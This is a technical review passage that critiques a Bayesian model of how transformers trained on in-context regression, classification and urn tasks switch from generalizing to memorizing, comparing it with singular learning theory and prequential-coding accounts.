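The estimate failed in one set of experiments. For classification with 16 numbers per item, the code for M and G compresses to about the same size when there are few tasks, and their losses are similar too. The formula therefore gives neither predictor a strong advantage, but the trained networks behaved almost exactly like M. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that memorizing a few items must be much simpler for a transformer than copying from the context. For the three maps in question, they multiplied the size of G's code by five, which improved the match, although the model still gave M too little weight in some cases. They are open about why they made this adjustment, but it adds a hand-chosen number to a model that otherwise has only three fitted ones.

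### A worked example

Let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, the loss gap be 0.05 and the complexity term be 10. The log odds of M are then

$$\eta = 0.05\sqrt{N} - 10$$

The last column of the table uses the earlier urn example, in which M gives red a probability of 0.31 and G gives it 0.5.

| Training steps (N) | Evidence term | Log odds of M | Weight on M | Predicted chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
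| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.499 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.405 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.311 |

The network generalizes almost perfectly at 10,000 steps and memorizes almost perfectly at 90,000, though the data and training method stay the same. An ideal learner, with $\alpha = 0$, would have given the two strategies equal weight after 200 steps.

Now suppose the network has more tasks to learn, so the complexity term doubles to 20 while the loss gap stays the same. The evidence term also has to double before the weights are equal. Since it grows with the square root of N, that takes four times as many steps, and the crossover moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the researchers stopped both runs at 100,000 steps, the first network would have almost finished switching to M, but the second would have only 1.5% of its weight on M. They would see a task-diversity threshold somewhere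 between the two networks' task counts.

The loss gap matters just as much. If the extra tasks also halved it to 0.025, the crossover would move to 640,000 steps.

The size of the complexity term also affects how sudden the switch looks. In the original example, M's weight rises from 1% to 99% between about 11,700 and 85,200 steps, a sevenfold increase in training time. With a complexity term of 100 and the same loss gap, the crossover would come at 4 million steps, but the same rise would take only about a 20% increase in training time.

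### The crossover time

The crossover time N* is the training time at which $\eta = 0$, so that the evidence term equals the complexity term. Solving for N gives

$$N^{*}(D) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ is greater than 1 when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so slow learning magnifies any change inside the brackets. Doubling the fraction multiplies N* by 4 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 16 when $\alpha = 0.75$.

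Adding tasks changes both parts of the fraction. M's table grows in proportion to D, so once the table is much larger than the rest of the code, the complexity term grows roughly as $D^{\beta}$, while the loss gap usually shrinks. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, for Markov chains, the loss of the simplest ideal memorizing predictor rose with the number of chains, while the losses of the other three ideal predictors, including both generalizing ones, stayed fairly stable.

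Suppose the gap shrinks as $D^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ describes how quickly M loses its advantage. Then

$$N^{*} \propto D^{\,(\beta + \delta)/(1-\alpha)}$$

The crossover time $N^*$ grows faster than $D$ when $\alpha + \beta + \delta > 1$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $N^*$ grows only as the square root of $D$ when the loss gap is constant, but as $D^{1.5}$ when the gap shrinks as $D^{-0.5}$.

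Wurgaft and colleagues attribute faster-than-linear growth to M's complexity and the slow accumulation of evidence. The formula allows this growth but doesn't guarantee it, because slow accumulation alone isn't enough. The prediction depends on the fitted values and on how the loss gap changes with D. For $\beta$ below 1, it also varies along the curve. The complexity term grows almost linearly with D while M's table is small compared with the rest of its code, and later its growth slows towards $D^{\beta}$.

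As the loss gap approaches zero, N* grows without limit. The gap could become negative in the classification setting, where M ignores the context and is not quite the best predictor for the training sequences. The evidence would then favour G, and if M were also the more complex predictor, the formula would give no crossover.

### Problems with the effective sample size

The effective sample size is a heuristic. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the ratio's denominator as the loss that a Bayesian learner removes in a single update, but they use a predictor's average loss. That average can be high just because the data are noisy, which has little to do with how much a learner gains from one more sequence.

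The formula also leaves open which predictor's loss to use, and the obvious answer doesn't work. In the derivation, the training data contribute $-N_{\text{eff}} L_Q$ to the log posterior of each predictor. If M's own loss goes into M's effective sample size, and G's into G's, then $L_Q$ cancels:

$$N_{\text{eff}}\, L_Q = \frac{A\,N^{1-\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\,L_Q}\, L_Q = \frac{A\,N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

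The result is the same for M and G, so the evidence term would be zero at every N and the network would never switch. The model works only if both predictors share one effective sample size. That assumption is reasonable, since the same network is learning from the same data, but it doesn't follow from the ratio.

The model also simplifies by treating $\gamma$ as constant across all values of D. If $L_Q$ is M's loss, $\gamma$ should fall as D increases, because M's predictions get worse. If it is G's loss, $\gamma$ should stay roughly constant, which is closer to the model's assumption. The starting excess loss, $A$, might also differ between networks trained on different numbers of tasks. A fit with one $\gamma$ could compensate for such changes by adjusting $\beta$, which also affects how the crossover time depends on D.

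$\gamma$ also contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, which the published derivation omits when it defines $\gamma$ as $A/L_Q$. The omission doesn't affect predictions within one fit, because $\alpha$ is the same throughout, but it matters when comparing settings. The factor is 2 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10 when $\alpha = 0.9$, so $\gamma$ could differ fivefold between two networks with the same $A$ and $L_Q$. If $\alpha$ were above 1, the sum, and therefore the evidence, would level off however long training continued.

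Another difficulty is that the model's predictions don't follow the power law it assumes. Well before the crossover, the weighted average is nearly identical to G, so its loss stays close to G's. The loss drops around the crossover and then stays close to M's, so it follows a step rather than a steady power-law decline. The power law may still describe how the network gradually gets better at carrying out either strategy, which the model leaves out. But then it is less clear why the power law should determine how quickly the network switches between them.

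The ratio's numerator has a more established meaning. It nearly equals the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which Finzi and colleagues use as a rough estimate of how much information the trained network has absorbed. They treat that information as the model's description length, which would put it on the complexity side of the tradeoff, while Wurgaft and colleagues use the numerator to measure evidence. The two uses are compatible, since a network has to absorb information to learn from evidence. But the connection to description length doesn't justify the effective sample size either.

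The general form $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ could still describe how slowly networks respond to data. The derivation gives only a loose argument for it, so its support has to come from how well it fits the networks.

### The exponent on complexity

The exponent $\beta$ has even less theoretical support. The derivation starts by clearly defining a predictor's prior probability as the total probability of all the weight settings that make the network compute it. Wurgaft and colleagues then replace this with $2^{-K^\beta}$. They base the general form on algorithmic information theory, but that theory gives $2^{-K}$, without $\beta$.

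In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured such a prior directly in simpler networks. They drew random weights for a 10-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function of seven binary inputs it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The researchers describe this pattern with an upper limit on each function's probability of the form $2^{-aK+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and K is again an estimate from compression. K is multiplied by a constant in the exponent, not raised to a power.

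With a constant multiplier, M's penalty would keep growing in proportion to D, whereas with $\beta$ below 1, each additional task adds less to the penalty than the one before. In principle, testing a wide enough range of D could distinguish the two forms. Mingard and colleagues' measurements don't settle which form applies to transformers, because they cover fully connected networks and functions with only yes-or-no outputs. A random network can compute such a function exactly but would almost never match the continuous probabilities of M or G exactly, so measuring the prior of M or G would require deciding how close a match has to be.

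An exponent below 1 also favors complex functions too heavily when there are many candidates. Mingard and colleagues point out that the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. A prior of $2^{-K}$ cancels this growth, so each level of complexity gets a similar total share of the probability. A prior of $2^{-K^\beta}$ with $\beta < 1$ is too weak to cancel it. With $\beta = 0.25$, functions of complexity 16 would have a combined weight of about $2^{14}$ before normalization, and functions of complexity 256 would have about $2^{252}$, so nearly all the probability would go to very complex functions.

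They observed a milder version of this in a network with unusually large random weights. Its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, yet the network mostly produced complex functions and generalized poorly, because there were so many more complex ones. The transformer model avoids this problem by considering only M and G, so it can't explain why the network arrives at these two out of all the predictors it could have learned.

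## How well does the model predict trained transformers?

Wurgaft and colleagues tested their model separately on each of the 72 maps. Each point on a map is one network at one moment in training. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs at 80% of the points and held back the other 20% as a check.

Many of the maps have more than 900 points, so choosing a separate weight for each point would take more than 900 parameters. The fit also requires an estimate of the loss gap, but a few positions early in each sequence produce very large losses, so an ordinary average varies a lot between samples. Wurgaft and colleagues instead used a median of means, which averages the data in several groups and takes the median of those averages.

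Averaged over the maps, the results were:

| Setting | Match with the networks' outputs | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Binary classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

### What the scores measure

R² is the share of the variation in the networks' outputs that the model reproduces. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average output. Agreement usually means the share of cases where two classifiers choose the same label, so guessing between two equally common labels would score 0.5.

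Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 if the model and the network rank the ball types in the same order by probability, even if the probabilities themselves differ. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) have a correlation of 1. This makes it a lenient measure for the urns, although the fitting used KL divergence, which does depend on the probabilities.

A high regression score is also easier to reach than it looks, because M and G often make nearly the same predictions on training tasks. For tasks of eight numbers with standard normal inputs, ignoring noise, ridge regression has a mean squared error of $8 - t$ after $t$ examples, when $t$ is below 8, and close to zero from the eighth example on. The variance of the outputs is 8, so over a context of 64 examples the error averages only about 7% of the variance. M identifies the task within the first few examples.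 So if a network behaved exactly like M, a model that wrongly predicted G everywhere would still have an R² above 0.9. With contexts of 16 examples, its R² would be about 0.8.

Relative distance is more informative, because it measures only how the network divides its weight between M and G. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that they did not fit the model to the relative-distance maps. In regression, however, fitting the outputs amounts to almost the same thing. Let $h^*$ be the mixture of M and G that comes closest to the network's outputs. With squared error as the distance $d$,

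$$d(h, h_{\text{pred}}) = d(h, h^*) + (p_M - d_{\text{rel}})^2\, d(G, M)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$, so fitting them can reduce the error only by bringing $p_M$ closer to the relative distance (before clamping), especially where M and G disagree most. A successful fit to the outputs should therefore produce a high correlation between $p_M$ and relative distance, and the correlation adds little independent evidence.

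The correlation is also a better test of where the switch happens than of how it happens. Suppose 45% of a map's points have a relative distance of 0, 45% have a relative distance of 1, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly in between. A model whose predictions were right in the two large regions and random in the boundary would still have a correlation of about 0.96. Misplacing the boundary would lower the correlation more. On a map with two equal regions and nothing in between, putting 5% of the points in the wrong region would lower it to about 0.9. Values of 0.98 and 0.99 are good evidence that the model locates the boundary accurately over a thousandfold range of task diversity, but much weaker evidence that it correctly predicts how a network's behavior changes across the boundary.

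### Removing the parameters one at a time

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed each parameter in turn and refitted the rest. The match got worse every time.

Without $\alpha$, evidence accumulates at a constant rate, and the model memorizes much too quickly. In the earlier worked example, M's weight rises from 1% to 99% over a sevenfold increase in training time with $\alpha = 0.5$, but would need only a 2.7-fold increase with $\alpha = 0$ and the same complexity term. Without $\beta$, the complexity penalty is far too strong.

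The need for $\gamma$ is less surprising, since it mostly converts units. In the urn runs with the shortest contexts, each training step uses 64 sequences of 128 draws, or 8,192 draws in all. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would assume, without reason, that the first step counts as exactly one observation.

These ablations show that the formula needs all three parameters. They compare it only with reduced versions of itself, so they don't show whether it needs the theory behind those parameters or how much the loss gap and the complexity estimates contribute to the fit. An alternative formula could set the log odds of M to $a \ln N - b \ln D + c$. This also has three parameters and produces a sloping boundary, but it doesn't use losses or compressed files.

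### The shape of the switch

The model also makes predictions about how a single network changes during training. If D stays fixed, M's weight should follow an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. To check this in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues took $\alpha$ from the main fit and fitted a curve to each run separately:

$$d_{\text{rel}} \approx \frac{a}{1 + e^{-b\,(N^{1-\alpha} - N_0)}}$$

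The curves followed the measurements closely. Even at high task diversity, where the networks still generalized at the end of training, the relative distance rose slowly along part of an S-shaped curve.

Each of these curves has its own height $a$, steepness $b$ and midpoint $N_0$. Once fitted to a map, the Bayesian model predicts a height of 1, a steepness of $\gamma \Delta L$, and a midpoint equal to the complexity term divided by $\gamma \Delta L$. Comparing each curve's fitted values with these predictions would be a harder test than checking for an S-shape, which many gradual transitions share.

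The model also implies that behavior should change fastest near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with the second derivative of relative distance, which measures how sharply a curve bends, and reported that it was largest at the boundary. But they calculated it from the fitted logistic curves, and every logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so the result adds no evidence beyond the good fit of the curves.

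The second derivative is also a less direct test of the prediction than the first derivative, which measures steepness. When a logistic curve is plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, its second derivative is zero at the midpoint and largest in magnitude at about 21% and 79% of the curve's full height.

A further prediction, about how the crossover time grows with task diversity, needs much longer training runs.

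### Wider networks memorize more

Networks with wider feed-forward layers kept memorizing at higher task diversities than narrower networks did. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model to networks of different widths, the best-fitting value of $\beta$ fell as width increased, roughly along an exponential curve. They suggest that larger networks may penalize complexity less.

Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. In the earlier example, with G at 4,096 bits and M at 65,536, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 cuts the complexity term by about half. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the crossover then takes about a quarter as long to arrive.

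The model can fit the effect of width but did not predict it. The formula does not link a network's width to $\beta$, and the link appeared only in the refitted parameters. Wider networks may also learn faster, which would affect $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The main experiments used three widths (32, 256 and 512), too few to distinguish an exponential decline from other falling curves. The effect may not continue in larger networks, since extra width did not change the threshold of Raventós and colleagues' larger transformer.

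### Early training and a correction by hand

Without a cut-off, the formula would classify an untrained network as an almost perfect generalizer, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once the network is close enough to some mixture of M and G. They use a cut-off of 20% for urns and classification, and a stricter 10% for regression, where the errors vary more. They chose both percentages heuristically.

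The error falls quickly, so the cut-off excludes only a short part of training. But the cut-off depends on the network's outputs, which the model is supposed to predict, so nobody could use it to forecast when the model will begin to apply. The excluded part may also contain a distinct stage of learning. The kernel machines that Turnbull and Simon studied first predict from the average of the training tasks, and only later estimate the task from the context. A model whose only strategies are M and G can't represent the first stage.

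Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five for three classification maps, which can reverse the prior's preference. Suppose both predictors compress to 4,096 bits, so the prior favours neither. If G counts as 20,480 bits and $\beta$ is 0.25, the prior favours M by about 16 to 1 before training begins. Much of the preference for M at low task diversity in these maps comes from this correction, so the good match that followed is little evidence that compressed file size measures what is simple for a transformer.

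### Networks that stop short of full memorization

With enough training, the model gives M nearly all the weight whenever M has the lower loss on the training tasks. Many networks trained with a constant learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the network's parameters) did not shift that fully to M. Their relative distance rose and then levelled off below 1, as it clearly did in an urn network trained on 256 tasks. The logistic curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the runs therefore did not all have a height of 1.

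They suspected the constant learning rate, and drew a "very rough parallel" with a classic result that one random sampling method is more likely to find the most probable solution if its randomness fades slowly. They repeated some of the urn and regression experiments with learning-rate annealing, which lowers the learning rate as training continues. The rate fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a network that had trained for 100 times as long learned at a tenth of the rate.

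Annealing brought some networks much closer to the predicted curve, but the improvement depended on the training setup. Networks that followed the curve in a shorter run could level off in a longer one. In regression, annealing worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, but failed with 5,000.

The formula has no term for the learning-rate schedule. A schedule could affect $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but as long as $\alpha$ is below 1, those parameters change only how fast M gains weight. They can't make the weight settle at 0.7, for example. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their current assumptions don't account for this behavior.

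The plateau might also come from averaging over tasks. A relative distance of 0.7 could mean that the network gives M 70% of the weight on every task, as the Bayesian model assumes, or that it has fully memorized about 70% of its tasks and still generalizes on the others. Gibson and colleagues scored memorization separately for each of their Markov chains by comparing the network's loss on sequences from that chain with the loss of a generalizing predictor. A lower loss for the network suggests that it has memorized something about the chain, although they caution that biases in its predictions can also lower its loss. A similar score for each urn would help to distinguish the two explanations.

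### Sequences from new tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks, and they call extending it to new tasks an important next step. That extension matters because the task-diversity threshold and transience both concern performance on new tasks. M and G also tend to disagree more on those tasks, so a wrong weight would be easier to detect.

The model makes a strong prediction about new tasks because it fixes the weights of M and G at the end of training. Suppose training on the two urns, with red probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, has left M with 99% of the weight, and the context now shows 50 red and 50 blue balls. With fixed weights, the network should still put the chance of red at about 30%. But this sequence is about 1,500 times as probable under G as under M, so a learner that also updated the weights from the context would give G about 94% of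 the weight and put the chance of red at about 49%.

At low task diversity, the evidence favours fixed weights. Cagnetta and Christensen's 32-urn transformer did worse than uniform guessing on new urns. A network that could fall back on G whenever the context didn't fit its training urns would have done much better. This might not hold near the boundary, where networks have not yet lost the ability to generalize.

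### How hard was the test?

Fitting three parameters to each of 72 maps takes 216 parameters. (Every combination of the settings would give 72 maps, but the paper's appendix describes only one feed-forward width for classification with 16 numbers per item, which would make it 66 maps and 198 parameters.) Each map gets its own values, so a good fit on one map is not a prediction about another. The average scores don't show whether $\alpha$ stays the same or changes in a regular way when the contexts grow from 128 draws to 256, as it should if it measures how efficiently a transformer learns from data.

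The held-out points are not a demanding test either. The 11 runs have more than 900 points in total, or more than 80 checkpoints each, so a held-out checkpoint will usually have fitted ones from the same run just before and after it. Since the networks mostly change gradually, a model that fits the neighbouring checkpoints should fit the one in between. Each larger training set also contains all the tasks in the smaller ones, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of D but means the runs are not fully independent.

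Holding out 20% of the points mainly guards against overfitting, which is unlikely when only three parameters are fitted to hundreds of points. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the predictions as almost perfect in "seen / unseen settings", but their averages don't separate the fitted points from the held-out ones.

Leaving out whole runs would be a harder test. For example, researchers could fit the model to networks with up to 256 tasks and predict those with 512 or more. They could also fit the first 20,000 steps and predict the remaining 80,000. The longer urn runs that measure crossover time come closest to such a test.

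Still, the model was less flexible than its 216 parameters might suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the loss gap and the compressed sizes separately from the fitting, so they could not adjust those inputs to suit the networks, except on the three corrected maps. On each map, the same three values had to work for all 11 task diversities. One short formula did this for counting balls, estimating slopes and matching labels, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

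### Evidence from other groups

The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Other groups have reproduced the behavior it models, but with different methods. Aswadi and colleagues inferred the networks' beliefs from their continuations and did not refit the three-parameter formula, so their work supports the description in terms of M and G more than the equation for the weights.

Cagnetta and Christensen also saw networks trained on the urn task generalize first and memorize later. They call the Bayesian framework "phenomenological", meaning it describes the pattern without deriving it from the properties of the data. Their own theory of when the switch happens has no fitted parameters.

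An experiment by Turnbull and Simon is harder to reconcile with the formula. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 regression tasks, where each task was a list of eight numbers. They adjusted every set so that the tasks averaged zero and varied equally in all directions. The sets then differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a normal distribution. In one set it had the value that ordinary random draws produce, in another it was 30% of its initial value, and in the third it was zero.

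All three networks first approached ridge regression. The network trained on the ordinary tasks began to memorize first, and the one trained on tasks with a reduced cumulant began later. The network trained on tasks with a cumulant of zero kept generalizing until training ended. M's loss on new tasks differed only slightly between the task sets, and Turnbull and Simon conclude that this difference doesn't explain the timing.

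The Bayesian formula can explain a later switch only through a smaller loss gap, a more complex M, or different fitted parameters. All three networks were trained on the same number of tasks, so M's table had the same length. The two sets with altered cumulants also contained the mirror image $-w$ of every task $w$, so a program could store half the table and generate the rest. If the complexity estimate reflected this, the formula would predict an earlier switch for those two networks, but they switched later. A much smaller loss gap on the training tasks could still explain the delay, and computing M's and G's losses on the three sets would show whether it does.

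## Why would training favour the simpler strategy first?

The prior in the Bayesian formula initially favours the simpler predictor but doesn't explain why. Wurgaft and colleagues cite evidence of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simpler functions. The source of this bias determines what "simple" means and how the penalty on the memorizing predictor, M, should change with training time and the number of tasks. One explanation is based on how many settings of a network's weights carry out each strategy, and another on the training objective and its connection to data compression.

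### Counting the weights that work

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, applies Bayes' rule to a network's weights. Each setting of the weights has a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, and a strategy's posterior probability is the total for all the settings that carry it out. A strategy can therefore have a high posterior probability because it fits the data closely or because many settings produce it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why transformers trained on regression tasks generalize before they memorize.

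For example, suppose a network has a single weight, $w$, and its loss is lowest at $w = 0$. If the loss rises from there as $w^2$, any weight between −0.01 and 0.01 keeps the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum. If it rises as $w^4$, the range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1.

With $n$ observations, the likelihood of a setting falls off once its average loss exceeds the minimum by more than about $1/n$. The range of settings that remain likely is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ in the $w^2$ case and to $n^{-1/4}$ in the $w^4$ case, so it shrinks more slowly for the flatter solution as data accumulate.

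In a network with many weights, the surviving volume around a solution shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in each of $d$ weights and the other weights don't affect it, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. The coefficient is therefore something like half the number of parameters that a solution uses. A solution that occupies more of the space of possible weights has a lower coefficient.

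Multiplying the surviving volume by the likelihood at the solution, $e^{-n\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its average loss, gives the solution's approximate posterior weight before normalization. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

$$F \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The loss term in the free energy grows in proportion to the amount of data, n, while the complexity term grows only as log n. Complexity therefore matters most when there is little data, and with enough data the solution with the lowest loss has the most weight.

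### The odds between the two strategies

Subtracting M's free energy from that of the generalizing predictor, G, gives the log posterior odds of M. They can be set beside the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues:

$$\text{Free energy:}\quad \eta = n\,\Delta L - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\ln n$$

$$\text{Power law:}\quad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L - \ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$$

Both formulas weigh the loss gap, $\Delta L$, against a difference in complexity, and both predict a switch from G to M when M has the lower loss and the higher complexity. In the free-energy formula, evidence accumulates at a constant rate and the penalty on M rises slowly, whereas in the power-law formula, evidence accumulates at a decreasing rate and the penalty stays fixed.

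For example, let the loss gap be 0.05 and the difference in learning coefficients be 10:

| Observations (n) | Evidence for M | Penalty on M | Log odds of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 53 | −43 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 69 | −19 |
| 1,457 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The preference for G in this example increases until n reaches 200 and then declines, whereas in the power-law formula it is strongest before training starts. So the free-energy account doesn't need a prior that favours short programs. The preference for simplicity develops during learning, because the data eliminate M's weight settings faster than G's.

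The formulas also differ in how the crossover depends on complexity. In the free-energy formula, doubling the difference in learning coefficients to 20 moves the crossover from about 1,460 observations to about 3,230, a factor of 2.2, compared with 4 in the power-law formula with $\alpha = 0.5$. If crossover times grow much faster than the ratio of complexity to loss gap, the free-energy formula needs another assumption, such as the slow accumulation of evidence that Wurgaft and colleagues assume. That assumption is compatible with the formula, since one could replace n with an effective sample size.

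The free-energy formula is an approximation for large n that omits smaller terms, including the prior's contribution. Carroll and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between the two solutions. This assumption is weakest when n is small, which is also when the theory requires complexity to outweigh loss.

### Following the networks through training

If the theory carries over to ordinary training, the outcome should depend on task diversity, D. Carroll and colleagues expected the memorizing strategy, M, to have both lower loss and lower complexity than the generalizing strategy, G, when D is small, so the network would go straight to M. At intermediate D, M should still have lower loss but higher complexity, so the network should approach G before M. At high D, M should have only slightly lower loss and much higher complexity, so the network should reach G and stay there until training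 ends.

The experiment used 24 two-layer transformers, each with 2.65 million parameters, trained on regression tasks of eight numbers with 16 examples per context. The number of tasks in the training list, D, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one more network saw a fresh task in every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights. Each larger task list contained the smaller ones, so every list included the same first task. Training lasted 150,000 steps, or about 154 million sequences.

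To compare the runs, the team gave every network the same 512 sequences from the shared task and recorded its 16 predictions on each. These 8,192 numbers describe a network at one moment in training, so a training run traces a path through a space with 8,192 dimensions. The team then applied principal component analysis to all the paths together to find the directions in which their points varied most.

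The main direction mostly tracked training progress. The second separated M from G, even though the researchers had left both predictors out of the analysis and added them to the plot only afterwards. This is independent evidence for describing the networks in terms of M and G, since relative distance assumes those two endpoints from the start. But the two directions together captured only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also differed in many ways that the plot doesn't show.

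The paths bent as the theory suggested. With few tasks they led directly to M, with more tasks they curved towards G on the way, and with many tasks they went to G and stopped. Loss on new tasks followed the same pattern:

| Training tasks (D) | Loss on new tasks during training | Behavior at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | dipped slightly, then rose | close to M |
| 16 to 128 | fell towards G's, then rose to M's | close to M |
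| 182 and 256 | fell, then rose part of the way | between M and G |
| 362 or more | fell and stayed low | close to G |

Curved paths alone would be weak evidence because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, principal component analysis produces smooth curves with turning points even from random walks. Their plots also changed noticeably when they selected the checkpoints differently. They trust the bends because the bends coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks, which doesn't depend on principal component analysis.

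That lowest point came after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256. The learning rate was still rising from zero over the first 50,000 steps, so step 2,600 changed the network much less than step 29,700. The larger task lists required more training, but the step counts are a poor guide to how much more.

### Measuring complexity in a trained network

The paths show what the networks did, but not whether complexity was the reason. For that, Carroll and colleagues had to estimate learning coefficients. They started from a network's final weights, $w^*$, and let the weights wander nearby, using gradient steps with added random noise and a weak pull back towards the starting point. The estimate depends on how much the loss rises on average:

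$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and is unrelated to the exponent in the power-law formula. If many nearby settings work almost as well as the final one, the sampler finds them, the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. Without the pull towards the start, the method gives 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$ in the single-weight examples, matching the exponents found by measuring ranges.

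M and G are formulas without weights, so they have no learning coefficient. The researchers used networks that had ended up close to M or G to represent them. The coefficient of the network trained on unlimited tasks served as the value for G, and the networks trained on many tasks had about the same coefficient. The coefficients of the memorizing networks started below that value and increased with D, crossing it at about the point where the networks began to generalize before memorizing. The loss gap between M and G shrank as D increased, also as expected.

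The low-D result means that storing a few tasks can be simpler for a transformer than ridge regression. This ranking came from a measurement, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues, working in a different setting, obtained a similar one for three classification maps only by enlarging G's code by hand.

Other parts of the measurement fit less well. The coefficient for the memorizing networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, which surprised the researchers. They suspect these networks were only approximating M. If the plateau is real, the shrinking loss gap, rather than M's growing complexity, would have to explain why networks trained on 128 tasks began to memorize so much later than those trained on 32. The sampler also had not fully settled for some networks trained on few tasks, whose low coefficients are central to the explanation. At high D, no network reached M, so the claim that M would be much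 more complex there is an extrapolation.

A more direct test is to follow the coefficient during training, since it should rise when a network switches from G to M. It did jump at about the step where loss on new tasks was lowest for some of the smaller intermediate values of D, but the jump was weak or absent for the larger ones. The coefficient also trended downward late in training in all the networks. Experiments led by Jesse Hoogland in 2024 had linked a similar fall to many internal weights collapsing towards zero, and Carroll and colleagues think this process may have hidden the change they were looking for.

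Three smaller transformers behaved similarly, so the pattern doesn't depend on one network size. But the theory describes a Bayesian learner that considers all weight settings at once, while a trained network follows one path. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flat regions influence that path too, through a principle that nobody has yet worked out. The theory and the results differ most visibly at high D. The free-energy formula predicts that M should eventually win for any finite number of tasks, but the networks showed no sign of switching from G to M. The researchers consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to change late in training as possible explanations, but don't reach a conclusion.

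The formula also can't explain grokking, the reverse of transience, in which a network moves late in training from a complex solution to a simple one. This is because, when two solutions have equal loss, the formula favours the simpler one at every n. Explaining the late move would require the smaller terms that the formula omits.

### Next-token training as compression

Other researchers have looked for the preference in the training objective. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) shows that the usual next-token loss equals the length of a message in a scheme called prequential coding. The sender transmits a dataset one item at a time, encoding each item with a model fitted to the items already sent. The receiver fits the same model to the same items, so the sender never needs to transmit the model.

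An item to which the current model gives probability p costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the message length is the sum:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i} -\log_2 p(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

If G encodes draws from an urn with two colours, four red balls in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. These multiply to 1/5, so the message takes about 2.3 bits. The sequence red, blue, red, blue takes about 4.9 bits. The message is short when G can predict the pattern after a few draws, because the later draws then take few bits.

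Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a network trained to shorten such messages will learn to infer simple models from its context. They compared ordinary next-item training with a version in which the network had to predict items already in the context, which rewards fitting the context but not learning quickly. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the network trained on items already in the context fitted high-order polynomials, while the ordinary one found simpler curves closer to the truth. The difference was largest with short contexts and disappeared with long ones.

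This is good evidence that next-token training discourages overfitting within a context. But it doesn't explain why a network would choose G over M, because it concerns the simplicity of the model inferred from one sequence, such as a particular line or curve. M and G are different learners, and each infers a model from every sequence. M produces the shorter messages on the training tasks, so the training objective alone favours M.

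The missing cost is the length of the learner. A receiver who doesn't already have the learner, T, needs $K(T)$ further bits, where K is again Kolmogorov complexity. The full message for a collection of sequences then has length

$$K(T) + \sum_{\text{sequences}} L_{\text{preq}}$$

This restores the tradeoff. If M takes 60,000 more bits to describe than G but saves 2 bits per sequence, M becomes the better choice after 30,000 sequences. But ordinary training minimizes only the sum on the right. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training on many tasks keeps $K(T)$ low by preventing the network from memorizing any single dataset, and they suggest methods for reducing it deliberately. They don't derive a preference for short learners from the loss.

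They propose that networks generalize at high task diversity because the transformer may lack the capacity to store all the tasks, and so learns a simpler approximation that covers more of them. Like other capacity-based explanations, this doesn't account for transience. Wurgaft and colleagues say this work reaches a conclusion similar to theirs about loss and complexity. The two agree less closely than that suggests, because the compression argument needs a separate reason for $K(T)$ to matter during training.

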